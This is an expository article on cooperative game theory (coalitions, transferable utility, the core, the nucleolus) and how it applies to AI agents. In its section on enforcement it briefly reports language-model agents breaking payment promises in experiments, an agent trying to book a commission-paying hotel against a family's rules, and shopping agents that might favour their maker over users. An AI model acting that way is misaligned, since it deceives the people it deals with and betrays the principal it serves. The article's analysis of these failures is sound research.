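# Coalition formation and cooperative game theory among AI agents

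## What does cooperative game theory describe?

Cooperative game theory is the branch of game theory that studies situations in which several agents may earn more together than apart and can make binding agreements. People use it to work out which groups will form and how the members will divide what they earn. An agent is anything that makes choices and does better or worse by some measure, such as a person, a firm, a political party or a computer program. Economists and mathematicians developed the theory from the 1940s onwards with people and firms in mind. Computer scientists began applying it in the 1990s to programs that divide work among themselves, and researchers now also apply it to AI agents that learn from experience and to agents built on large language models.

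### Choosing alone and choosing as a group

The other branch, non-cooperative game theory, starts from the single agent. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each player acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others" and looked for an equilibrium, meaning one strategy per player such that nobody gains by changing strategy while the rest keep theirs. In a cooperative game, as Nash described it, players may talk beforehand and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire".

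In a cooperative game, players can make *binding agreements*, which they either cannot break or are reliably punished for breaking. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) gives the example of two parties in a parliament that sign an agreement on how to vote together. If nothing enforces the agreement, each party will keep it only when doing so is in its interest, and the game is non-cooperative.

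The names of the two branches are a little misleading. Strass (2026) points out in *Cooperative Games* that players in a non-cooperative game can still cooperate when it benefits them, and players in a cooperative game are usually just as self-interested. Suppose a programmer promises to deliver code next week in return for money today. In a non-cooperative analysis, the question is whether the programmer would still deliver after being paid, whereas a cooperative analysis assumes delivery and is concerned with the price.

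The two approaches also differ in how much detail they keep. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes three ways to represent the same situation, each less detailed than the last. The first is a tree that shows who moves when, and what each player knows at that point. The second leaves out the timing and lists only each player's strategies and the payoffs from every combination of them. The third leaves out the strategies too, and records only what each group could achieve. Cooperative game theory mostly uses the third.

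Leaving out so much makes cooperative theory more robust. Non-cooperative predictions can change with small details of procedure, such as who makes the opening offer, and often nobody knows those details. But a cooperative model doesn't describe how the players reach their bargain. Nash wanted to add that description by modeling the negotiation as a series of moves in a larger non-cooperative game and solving that game. Economists still pursue this project, which Serrano and others call the Nash program.

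### Three agents and a table of numbers

Suppose there are three software agents, a planner (A), a coder (B) and a tester (C). Clients pay for finished work, and different groups of these agents can complete different jobs.

| Who works together | What they can sell | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | nothing (a plan without a program) | 0 |
| B alone | nothing (code that fits no client's needs) | 0 |
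| C alone | nothing (there is no program to test) | 0 |
| A and B | a well-planned program, untested | 60 |
| A and C | a specification with tests, for a client who has coders | 40 |
| B and C | small, tested repairs | 20 |
| A, B and C | a well-planned, tested program | 90 |

The three agents are the *players*. A *coalition* is a set of players that agree to act together. A single player also counts as a coalition, and the *grand coalition* contains all the players. The right-hand column of the table is the *characteristic function*, usually written v, which gives the total value each coalition can secure. So v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0, v(AB) = 60, v(AC) = 40, v(BC) = 20 and v(ABC) = 90. An empty coalition earns nothing. The list of players and v define the game completely, without any further facts about planning, coding or testing.

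The numbers can also be savings rather than sales, as in one of Strass's examples. Three hospitals each need an x-ray machine. A small machine costs 5 million dollars and can serve any two of them, and a large one costs 9 million and can serve all three. Each hospital on its own would spend 5 million and save nothing. Two hospitals that share a small machine spend 5 million instead of 10, so their coalition is worth 5 million. All three together spend 9 million instead of 15, so the grand coalition is worth 6 million.

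The function v can also describe voting. *Computational Coalition Formation*, by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, describes an imaginary parliament of 101 members that decides by simple majority how to spend a billion dollars. The Liberals have 40 seats, the Conservatives 30, the Moderates 22 and the Greens 9. A coalition is worth a billion dollars if it has at least 51 seats and nothing otherwise. Any two of the three larger parties can form a winning coalition, but the Greens and only one of them cannot, since even with the Liberals they have only 49 seats. So v shows that adding the Greens never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, which is far from obvious from the seat counts.

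Assigning each coalition a single number assumes that what a group can earn does not depend on how outsiders organise themselves. This assumption often fails in markets, where a group's prices depend on its competition. Elkind and colleagues use the term partition function games for more general models, in which a coalition's value depends on what other coalitions exist. They note that games with a single number per coalition are much easier to work with. Whether the assumption suits AI agents is part of the broader question of when the theory applies to them.

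### Value that can change hands

The table gives A and B 60 together but does not show who holds the money. This makes sense only if they can split it as they like. *Transferable utility* is value that one agent can pass to another without loss, as with money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern founded the field with their 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They assumed that everyone's aim is money, or a single commodity that is just as divisible and freely transferable, and that this commodity is identical with whatever satisfaction each participant desires.

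Many rewards cannot be transferred between players. When researchers at different universities write a paper together, each one's credit towards promotion comes from their own university, and they cannot give it to a co-author. Elkind and colleagues use this case to introduce *non-transferable utility*. In their numerical example, two players in a coalition must choose between action x, which gives them 5 and 1, and action y, which gives them 2 and 7. If they can pay each other, both prefer y, because it yields 9 in total rather than 6, and they can split the 9 into, say, 6 and 3, which gives each of them more than x would. If they cannot, the first player prefers x and the second prefers y, and the larger total from y does not resolve their disagreement.

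Without transfers, one number per coalition is not enough, and the model has to list every combination of individual payoffs that the coalition could bring about. Transferable utility is the special case in which the list for A and B consists of all the pairs of payoffs that add up to 60 or less. Sometimes a rule or a moral objection prevents transfers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), a background paper to that year's economics prize, mentions the American market for newly qualified doctors, where hospitals fix wages before the matching begins, and organ donation, where many people find payment repugnant. Nash thought it "unnecessarily restrictive" to build transfers into the theory from the start. Most work on software agents assumes transfers anyway because the mathematics is simpler, and the three-agent example does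 the same.

### Which groups form, and who gets what

A *coalition structure* divides all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. Three agents can form five coalition structures. All three can work together and earn a total of 90. Two can work together while the third stays alone, which earns 60, 40 or 20 depending on the pair. All three can also stay alone and earn nothing.

In this example, the largest group earns the most. The game is also *superadditive*, which means that whenever two coalitions with no member in common merge, the merged coalition can earn at least as much as the two could separately. In symbols, v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any such S and T. For instance, A and B earn 60 together and C earns 0 alone, while all three earn 90 together. The other mergers also satisfy this condition. In a superadditive game, bringing everyone together never lowers the total,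 so theorists usually assume that the grand coalition forms and turn to how its members divide the earnings.

The condition holds if two merged teams can go on working exactly as before, but they can't always do so. Strass gives a counterexample in which one group uses the text editor emacs, another uses vi, and each finishes its part of a job in eight hours. If they have to work together, they may take longer. Where a larger team brings more meetings, messages or mistakes, the best coalition structure may consist of several small groups, and finding it becomes a separate problem.

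Now for the division. An *imputation* is a division that pays out everything and gives no agent less than it could earn alone. In the example this means three payments, none of them negative, that add up to 90. Thirty each is an imputation. So is 90 for the planner and nothing for the others. Payments of 40, 30 and 10 fail, because 10 of the 90 has gone to nobody; 60, 40 and −10 fail, because the tester would do better by staying at home. (Elkind and colleagues use the word more widely, for any coalition structure, in which case each coalition must pay out exactly what it has earned. If A and B work as a pair and C stays alone, A and B share 60 and C has 0, with no payments between the pair and C.)

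An imputation gives each agent at least what it could earn alone, but it may give a pair of agents less than the two could earn together. Game theorists have therefore proposed various *solution concepts*, rules that use the characteristic function to select one division or a set of them. The core and the nucleolus are based on which divisions a group would have reason to reject, while the Shapley value is based on what each agent deserves for its contribution. Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of what free bargaining would lead to and the Shapley value mainly as a recommendation, though he concedes that this classification is a simplification and that authors disagree about it.

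Which groups form and who gets what are separate questions, and one can sometimes be answered without the other. If a single company owns all three agents and cares only about total earnings, it only needs to find the best coalition structure, and how it divides the 90 among them doesn't matter. The split does matter if the agents have different owners, because each owner has to find the deal worth joining.

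For self-interested agents, the two questions depend on each other. Suppose A and B can earn 60 together, and A proposes to keep 50 and leave B with 10. B and C can earn 20 together, so B could offer C 5 and keep 15. C would accept, since C gets nothing if A and B pair up. A must therefore offer B more, so the possible coalition between B and C affects the terms between A and B even if it never forms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this was the central fact about games with three or more players, and wrote that the alliances nobody enters have a "virtual" existence which helps to shape the actual one. For the simplest three-player game, in which any two players can gain by combining against the third, they expected a theory to show how the partners must share the gains to keep either from deserting, but not which pair would form.

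In a *hedonic game*, each agent cares only about which agents are in its own coalition, so there is nothing to divide and the only question is which coalitions will form given the agents' preferences. Friends choosing tables at a dinner are roughly in this position. A game with money becomes hedonic if the sharing rule is fixed in advance. Suppose the platform on which A, B and C work requires equal shares. Then A gets 30 with B, 20 with C, 30 in the full group and 0 alone, and can rank the possible coalitions before anyone negotiates. B gets 30 with A, 10 with C and 30 in the full group. C gets 20 with A, 10 with B and 30 in the full group. C therefore prefers the full group, while A and B do not mind whether C joins them.

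### Where the theory came from

The idea of an agreement that no group wants to upset is older than game theory. Francis Edgeworth described it in 1881 for traders who can withdraw from a market and deal among themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the formal tools in 1944, including the characteristic function and the model with transferable utility that, according to Forgó, most analysts have used ever since. Their solution was a set of imputations, because they had found that no single imputation would work in general. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley were the first to explicitly study the core as a solution in its own right, in the 1950s. Shapley's *A value for n-person games*, from 1953, began from a different problem. If players can evaluate every prospect they face, they should also be able to evaluate the prospect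 of having to play a game. Shapley adopted three assumptions from von Neumann and Morgenstern: that utility is objective and transferable, that games are cooperative, and that the characteristic function represents them adequately.

Researchers in multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that deals with several programs acting in a shared environment, took up the subject in the early 1990s. Until then, most of their work on agreement had concerned either deals between two agents or procedures, such as voting, that committed the entire group. Work on coalitions covered groups of sizes in between. *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (Shehory and Kraus, 1995), written for a 1993 workshop, considers programs that pursue goals set by their operators and join a coalition only if each member gains by it. *Task Allocation via Coalition Formation Among Autonomous Agents* (1995),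 by the same two researchers, gives a method by which agents can sort themselves into groups for a set of tasks without a central controller. The method is "any-time", meaning that it can be stopped early and still give a usable answer. Their longer treatment, *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (1998), covers both tasks that no single agent can do and tasks that a group merely does better.

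Economists had often assumed that the grand coalition forms and had concentrated on how to divide its value. Computer scientists shifted the emphasis to finding the groups, because a designer of software agents frequently has to do that first, and quickly. By 1999, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues were calling coalition formation "a key topic in multiagent systems" in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*. They faced a difficulty that is absent with three agents, because many agents can often form too many coalition structures to check them all.

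## When does the theory fit AI agents?

The planner, coder and tester in the three-agent example fit the theory unusually well. They keep their agreements and can pay one another without loss. Each group earns the same amount whatever the other agents do, and everyone knows from the start who is taking part and what each group can earn. *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (Airiau, 2013), a survey for computer scientists, states several of these assumptions explicitly: a common currency, coalition values that all the agents know, and values that depend only on a coalition's members. Whether AI agents satisfy these assumptions depends largely on who owns the agents and where they operate.

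### Keeping an agreement

Suppose A and B agree to sell a planned program for 60 and keep 30 each. A has to write the plan first. Once B has the plan, B could demand 50 of the 60, and A would be better off accepting 10 than getting nothing for work it has already done. If A foresees this, A may never start, and the pair earns 0. Economists call this the hold-up problem. So v(AB) is 60 only if something makes B keep the agreement.

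One remedy is a contract between the agents' owners. Nobody can sue B, because it is software, but a court can order B's owner to pay damages. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that compensation cannot undo every harm, and that a legal duty does not by itself give an agent a reason to care about breaking it. The other side must also be able to find the owner, and the loss must be large enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

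Escrow can work without a court. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes an agent that hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the program checks the proof and releases the money. This works well if a program can check whether the job is done. It could check that B's code passes C's tests, but checking that A's plan was good would be hard. Smart contracts also control only what happens on the blockchain, and agents do things outside it, such as booking hotels and sending documents.

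A platform operator can control more of the agents' actions if they have to use its tools. It can hold back a payment, block a message or expel an agent, but everyone then has to trust the operator.

Another idea is to inspect the other agent's code before dealing with it. This is hard with a language model, whose behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, and a hired agent's client may not even have access to those numbers. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore propose running the agent inside a program called the Airlock, whose software both parties can inspect and verify. The parties write their contract in a formal language, and for every action the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only after verifying the proof.

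In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, with a budget of 2,000 euros and a rule that every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained a visa, the Airlock releases 300 euros to the agency, and the family cannot block the payment.

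The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. They also have to state precisely what they want, which is difficult for work such as planning. So far Ciliberto and colleagues have developed the scheme for one agent under one contract, so using it for a coalition of three would require extending it.

Experiments give some idea of how much agents lose when nothing enforces their agreements. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language models, all released before 2026, to maximize their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. On a scale from 0, the payoff if everyone plays selfishly, to 100, the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 without enforcement. They averaged 80 with contracts that automatically moved points between players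 depending on their actions, and about 70 when players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they all knew in advance.

Agreements sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because an agent that cheats may lose later deals. Tewolde and colleagues proved that repeated play and reputation can sustain full cooperation among rational players, as can contracts and mediators. In practice, repeated play with the same partner reached 59, but play with changing partners whose past behavior was visible reached only 23 to 32. Reputation may be especially weak for AI agents because an owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start another.

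Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested promises more directly. Two copies of the same model had to cross a board of colored squares, and each could promise to pay for some of the other's later moves. On average, the models failed to honor 32% of these promises when they fell due, including promises they could no longer afford to keep. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. When a program made the agreed payments automatically, the pair's total score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

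The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with an automatic contract, and only 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each move. Players with an ordinary-language contract tended to treat it as sufficient and turn down further trades that they needed. Enforcement could not secure those trades because the contract did not cover them.

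### Agents that can pay one another

Transferable utility first requires a way for agents to pay, and by 2026 several systems offered one. x402, a payment standard developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay for data or computing as part of requesting it from a web service. The server replies with a price, the agent sends back a signed authorization, and an intermediary transfers the money, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to govern the standard, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard and Google.

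Genuine use is much harder to establish. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled 44.1 million dollars, about 32 cents each. But 21% of them went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. They could only estimate that independent payments were worth between 188,000 and 20.3 million dollars. Still, agents clearly can pay each other, and the theory only requires that they be able to do so when a deal calls for it.

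The theory also requires the payment to be worth something to the agent that receives it. A purchasing agent told to save as much of its budget as possible gains a dollar from every dollar it receives. A coding agent whose only goal is to pass a set of tests gains nothing from the same dollar, unless it can buy something that helps it pass them. Compute and usage credits fall in between, because their value can change when one agent transfers them to another. An hour of processor time may be decisive for an agent with a large unfinished job but worthless to one that has finished.

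If agents have only task goals, their utility is not transferable. Their owners can often solve this by paying one another, whatever goals the agents have. It then makes more sense to treat the owners as the players.

### When outsiders change what a group can earn

A coalition's value does not depend on what outsiders do if the groups have separate customers and resources. Groups of AI agents often share both. Two teams that rent the same processors may slow each other down, and two teams that sell similar programs may take each other's customers. Economists call such effects *externalities*.

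Suppose that C, the tester in the three-agent example, also writes a simple program of its own. Clients will pay 12 for it as long as A and B work separately. If A and B unite, their better program attracts most of these clients, and C earns only 4. The other numbers stay the same, but v(C) no longer has a single correct value.

A *partition function* solves this by giving each coalition a value for every coalition structure it might be part of. If V is this function and vertical bars separate coalitions, then V(C; A | B | C) = 12 and V(C; AB | C) = 4. The externality is negative because C is worse off when A and B unite. It would be positive if A and B sold untested programs to clients who then paid C to test them.

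The difference affects bargaining because the value of leaving depends on a guess about what the others will do next. Suppose A and B offer C 8 of the 90 that all three could earn together. C should accept if A and B would stay together without C, since C would then earn only 4 alone. If they would split up, C should refuse and earn 12.

One way to avoid guessing is to assume the worst. A coalition's value is then the most it can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. If the coalition S chooses a joint plan x, the outsiders choose a plan y, and u(x, y) is what S earns as a result, then

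v(S) = max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)].

This value is calculated by finding the outsiders' most damaging reply to each plan that S could adopt, then choosing the plan whose worst result is best. In a variant, S chooses after seeing what the outsiders do, which can raise its value but never lower it. The lecture notes *Outside of the traditional games* present this kind of calculation as a way to obtain characteristic functions. The calculation suits the zero-sum games from which von Neumann and Morgenstern started, because the outsiders in those games gain whatever the coalition loses.

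In most other games, outsiders who hurt the coalition also lose something themselves. The worst-case value of C is 0, because A and B could give their program away and leave C with 0. But A and B would give up 60 by doing so, and they have no obvious reason to.

Assuming the worst case makes leaving look so unattractive that too many divisions look stable. Payments of 50 to A, 38 to B and 2 to C would count as stable, even though C could leave and expect to earn 4. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) notes that worst-case values are known to produce large cores, so the theory rules out few divisions.

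*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reviews some less extreme assumptions. One is that the outsiders all split up, which gives C a value of 12, and another is that they all unite, which gives 4. The paper's own approach lets a coalition assign a probability to each possible arrangement of the outsiders. If C thinks A and B will unite with probability p, it expects to earn 12 − 8p by leaving, so it should accept the offer of 8 if p is at least one half. C's belief may be mistaken, but here C has good reason to expect A and B to unite, because they earn nothing apart.

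Calculating more than one value can also help. *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) derives both a pessimistic and an optimistic characteristic function for firms that share a resource. For C, the value is 4 under the least favorable arrangement of the others and 12 under the most favorable. An offer of 12 or more would therefore satisfy C whichever arrangement it expected.

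### Who is playing, and what they can do

The standard theory starts with a fixed list of players, but agents on an open network can join or leave at any time. Each new agent doubles the number of possible coalitions, so a previously stable division of the payoff may need a complete recheck. According to *Outside of the traditional games*, an agent that drops out of a negotiation without telling the others can leave them with an agreement for a group that no longer exists. An owner can also deliberately change the number of players by copying an agent or presenting one agent as several.

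The values of coalitions are often uncertain. Suppose v(ABC) is 90 if C is a good tester and 70 if C is a poor one. Then C adds either 30 or 10 to the 60 that A and B can earn without it. C's owner has a reason to exaggerate C's ability and may not know how good C is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that language-model agents can be strong in one area and weak in another, and that small changes in the wording of an instruction can affect their results. An agent's record on similar jobs helps, but it may go out of date when the owner switches to a new model.

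The players are not always obvious. Most agents act for a *principal*, the person or organization whose interests they are supposed to serve. If they do this faithfully, the principals are the players, and two agents with the same principal count as one player. But a shopping agent might favor products from the company that built it over products that would suit its user better. A model that treats the user as the player would then predict the wrong deals.

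### One owner or many

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for systems of agents. In the first, one organization governs all the agents. In the second, several organizations share an environment and agree on its rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

When one organization runs all the agents, it can use cooperative game theory as a design tool. It can assign the agents to teams itself, so it doesn't need to predict how they would bargain. It also doesn't need to divide the earnings among them, but it may still calculate each agent's share, for example to decide which agents should get more compute.

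However, common ownership does not guarantee common goals. The players in Wyse and colleagues' experiment were identical copies of a model, but each had instructions to maximize its own score, and they broke promises to each other. An owner who rewards each agent for its own output may create the same conflict within a fleet.

When agents have different owners or goals, the theory predicts which groups will form and on what terms, and the prediction can fail if any of its assumptions is false. Organizations that share a platform can make some of the assumptions true by providing escrow, a common currency and identity checks. On the open internet there may be nobody to provide these, so a non-cooperative model, in which agents keep only the promises that serve their interests, is often safer.

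| Assumption | Case where it holds | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements are binding | Two agents trade through escrow, and a program can check the work | An anonymous agent takes payment in advance and disappears |
| Utility is transferable | Purchasing agents try to save as much money as possible | Each agent cares only about its own test score |
| Outsiders do not affect a coalition's value | Teams have separate clients and processors | Teams compete for the same clients |
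| The set of players is fixed | A company assigns six agents to a project | Anyone can add agents to an open marketplace |
| Everyone knows what each coalition can earn | The same teams have done the same job many times | New agents arrive with untested abilities |

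## Which divisions will no group want to leave?

Suppose the planner, the coder and the tester have decided to work together but still have to split the 90. Any agreement will bind them once they sign it. Until then, one or two of them can leave and take a job of their own, so a proposal that gives some group less than it could earn by itself is likely to fail. The *core* is the set of proposals that give every group at least what it could earn by itself.

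### The core of the three-agent example

Write x_A, x_B and x_C for the three payments. A division is in the core if the payments add up to 90 and every smaller coalition receives at least what it could earn on its own:

- x_A ≥ 0, x_B ≥ 0 and x_C ≥ 0
- x_A + x_B ≥ 60
- x_A + x_C ≥ 40
- x_B + x_C ≥ 20

In any game, no group will want to leave a division that shares out exactly the value of the grand coalition among all the agents and satisfies x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, where x(S) is the total paid to the members of S and v(S) is the value they can obtain on their own.

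Since the total is 90, A and B receive at least 60 exactly when C receives at most 30. Similarly, B can receive at most 50 and A at most 70. Each agent's limit is the amount the group would lose if that agent left. Without A, for example, B and C would earn 20 instead of 90, so A can receive at most 70.

Payments of 40, 15 and 35 to A, B and C are outside the core, because A and B receive 55 and could leave to share 60. An equal split of 30 each is just inside the core, because A and B receive exactly 60. Payments of 70, 20 and 0 are also in the core, although C receives nothing. A's payment in the core can be anything from 10 to 70.

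Competition can make the core much smaller. Suppose a second tester, D, is just as good as C, and no team needs two testers. A, B and D can now earn 90 without C, so C's limit falls from 30 to 0, and D's limit is 0 for the same reason. Both testers therefore earn nothing in every core division, even though a tester still adds 30 to the team's earnings.

Strass gives a larger example with 100 people who each own a left shoe and 101 who each own a right shoe. A pair sells for 10 dollars. In the only core division, every left-shoe owner gets 10 dollars and every right-shoe owner gets nothing. With one fewer right-shoe owner, any fixed split of the 10 dollars between the two sides would be in the core. Critics of the core find it strange that one extra shoe changes the division so much.

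### When every division gives some group a reason to leave

In another version of this example, any two of the agents can earn 90, and all three together also earn 90. If they take 30 each, any pair receives 60 and could earn 90 by leaving. If A and B take 45 each, C can offer A 50 and keep 40, which is better for both. A pair has a reason to leave unless it already receives the whole 90, and this cannot be true of all three pairs at once, so the core is empty.

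The third agent adds nothing in that game, but a core can be empty even when every agent adds value. The three hospitals from Strass's earlier example save 6 million dollars by sharing a large x-ray machine, while any two save 5 million by sharing a small one. If all three share and split the savings equally, each gains 2 million, but two of them can leave and gain 2.5 million each. The three hospitals would then spend 10 million in total instead of 9 million.

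Voting often produces an empty core. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) explains that a game in which coalitions either win or lose has a non-empty core only if some player belongs to every winning coalition and so has a veto. In the imaginary four-party parliament, no party has a veto under simple majority rule. If a decision needed two thirds of the votes, or 68 of the 101 seats, the Liberals would have a veto, because the other parties hold only 61 seats. The core would then give the Liberals the entire billion dollars.

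Agents that trade data may face the same problem. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) shows that even with only three agents, every possible exchange can leave some group wanting to trade separately. A stable exchange always exists if additional data brings diminishing benefits and the cost of sharing each additional unit never falls, but it may not exist if either condition fails.

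### A test for an empty core

Trying out divisions one by one can find a core division but can never prove that none exists. In 1963, Olga Bondareva found a test that uses only the values of the coalitions to determine whether a core division exists. Shapley (1967) found the same test in *On balanced sets and cores*.

Serrano explains the test in terms of time. Imagine that each agent divides its working time among several coalitions, and that all the members of a coalition spend the same fraction of their time on it. These fractions are *balanced weights* if every agent's time adds up to exactly one full job. A coalition that works half the time earns half its value. The *Bondareva–Shapley theorem* says that the core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition. In symbols, the condition is

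Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for all balanced weights λ,

where λ(S) is the fraction of time that coalition S works and N is the set of all agents.

In the three-agent example, each agent could spend half its time with each of the other two. The three pairs would then earn ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 + ½ × 20 = 60, which is less than the 90 that all three earn together, so this timetable passes. The only others to check are those in which the agents work full time in separate groups, and the best of these also earns 60. The core is therefore non-empty. If every pair can earn 90, the half-time timetable earns ½ × 90 + ½ × 90 + ½ × 90 = 135, which is more than 90, so the core is empty.

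The proof that failing the test rules out a core division is simple. If every pair must receive at least 90, the three pairs' payments must total at least 270. That total counts each agent's payment twice, because each agent belongs to two pairs, so the agents need at least 135 between them. The converse, that passing the test guarantees a core division, is harder to prove. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva used the duality theory of linear programming, and Shapley gave a short proof using convex cones. By duality, the smallest total payment that would satisfy every coalition equals the earnings of the best timetable.

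The number of timetables to check grows very quickly with the number of agents. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) proves that it is close to 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! for large n, which is about 10^96 for 20 agents. The core of a 20-agent game has only about a million inequalities, so a computer would normally work with those directly. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem is more useful for proving that whole classes of games have a core, such as *convex* games, in which an agent adds more to a group the larger the group is.

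### Fines and subsidies

If the core is empty, a fine for leaving may still hold the group together. The *ε-core* is the set of divisions that would be stable if any coalition that left had to pay a fine of ε. Each coalition S smaller than the full group then needs only v(S) − ε to stay. The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε that leaves at least one stable division.

When every pair can earn 90, the smallest sufficient fine is 30. An equal split gives each pair 60, the same amount it would have left after earning 90 and paying the fine. Under any split, some pair receives 60 or less, so with a smaller fine that pair would gain by leaving.

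Another option is to pay the agents to stay. Bachrach and colleagues consider an outsider, such as a platform operator, that adds money to the grand coalition's earnings on condition that nobody leaves. The *cost of stability* is the smallest subsidy that makes the core non-empty. In this game the agents need 135 and earn 90, so the subsidy is 45. Each agent then receives 45, so each pair receives the 90 it could earn by leaving.

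The subsidy is larger than the fine, and the outsider has to pay it. Nobody pays a fine that works, because no group leaves, but someone must be able to collect it from agents that have left. For the hospitals, a fine of $1 million would be enough, but the subsidy would have to be $1.5 million, and a city council might hesitate to pay that much to prevent $1 million of waste.

Large groups can need very large subsidies. Bachrach and colleagues proved that in a superadditive game with n agents, the cost of stability is at most (√n − 1) times the value of the grand coalition. With 100 agents, the limit is nine times what the whole group earns. The worst cases come close to this limit as n grows, so it can't be lowered much.

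When the core is empty, it may be better to accept a slightly less valuable coalition structure that is stable in a weaker sense. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) calls a structure stable if no group wants to split off from its own coalition, and ignores groups that would draw members from several coalitions. At least one structure always meets this condition, because agents that each work alone cannot split further. In an eight-player example with an empty core, the best structure is worth 5,609 and the best stable one is worth 5,606, about 0.05% less.

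Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, suggest adjusting each coalition's value by a different amount instead of fining them all equally. They choose the adjustments with the smallest sum of squares that give the game a non-empty core. The core of the adjusted game then serves as the solution, and in large games it usually contains just one division.

### Choosing one division with the nucleolus

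The three-agent example has the opposite problem, since its core contains infinitely many divisions. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects one of them. It uses the *excess* of each coalition, which is what the coalition receives minus what it could earn alone:

e(S) = x(S) − v(S).

A coalition with a small excess has little to lose by leaving, and one with a negative excess would gain. The nucleolus makes the smallest excess as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on until only one division is left. (Many authors subtract the other way round and minimize the largest excess, which gives the same result.)

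The calculation for A, B and C takes two steps.

1. C alone has an excess of x_C. A and B together receive 90 − x_C and could earn 60, so their excess is 30 − x_C. These two excesses add up to 30, so the smaller one can't be more than 15. It reaches 15 only when C receives 15.
2. A and B now have 75 to share. The excess of A and C is x_A + 15 − 40, or x_A − 25, and that of B and C is x_B + 15 − 20, or x_B − 5. These two excesses add up to 45, so the smaller one is largest when both are 22.5. This gives A 47.5 and B 27.5.

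The nucleolus is therefore 47.5 for A, 27.5 for B and 15 for C. The table compares it with an equal split.

| Coalition | Excess at 30, 30, 30 | Excess at 47.5, 27.5, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 47.5 |
| B | 30 | 27.5 |
| C | 30 | 15 |
| A and B | 0 | 15 |
| A and C | 20 | 22.5 |
| B and C | 40 | 22.5 |

A and B would lose nothing by leaving under the equal split, while every coalition would lose at least 15 by leaving under the nucleolus. This margin helps if the agents slightly misjudge what each group can earn.

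The nucleolus lies in the core unless the core is empty, in which case it still gives a division. When every pair can earn 90, the nucleolus pays each agent 30, so every pair gets 30 less than it could earn.

Two older ideas, the *bargaining set* and the *kernel*, are based on the threats that agents can make against each other. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter-objection. Suppose all three agents receive 30 in the game with the empty core, and A objects to B's share by offering C 45 to leave with A. B can also offer C 45 and keep 45, so A's threat gives it no advantage over B. The kernel measures threats by their excess. For each pair of agents, the smallest excess among coalitions that contain the first but not the second must equal the smallest among those that contain the second but not the first, except where an agent already receives only what it could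 earn alone. When A, B and C receive 47.5, 27.5 and 15, both values are 22.5 for A and B, and 15 for each of the other two pairs. The nucleolus always belongs to the kernel, and the kernel to the bargaining set, so both offer a prediction when the core is empty.

### Does the core predict what agents do?

Serrano's case for the core as a prediction assumes "unfettered coalitional interaction", meaning that any group can meet and make a deal. Even then, if the core is empty, the only prediction is that no division will last. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, the *stable set*, is more specific. No coalition can do better by moving from one division in the set to another, but from any division outside the set, some coalition can do better by moving to one inside. When every pair can earn 90, one stable set contains the three divisions in which two agents take 45 each and the third gets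 nothing.

A large core is also a weak prediction, because A could receive anything from 10 to 70. Economists reply that the core shrinks as competition grows. Serrano cites a theorem by Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf about markets in which traders exchange goods, by which the core shrinks towards the outcomes that competitive prices would produce when the number of traders of each type increases. The theorem is little help with a team of three specialists who have no rivals.

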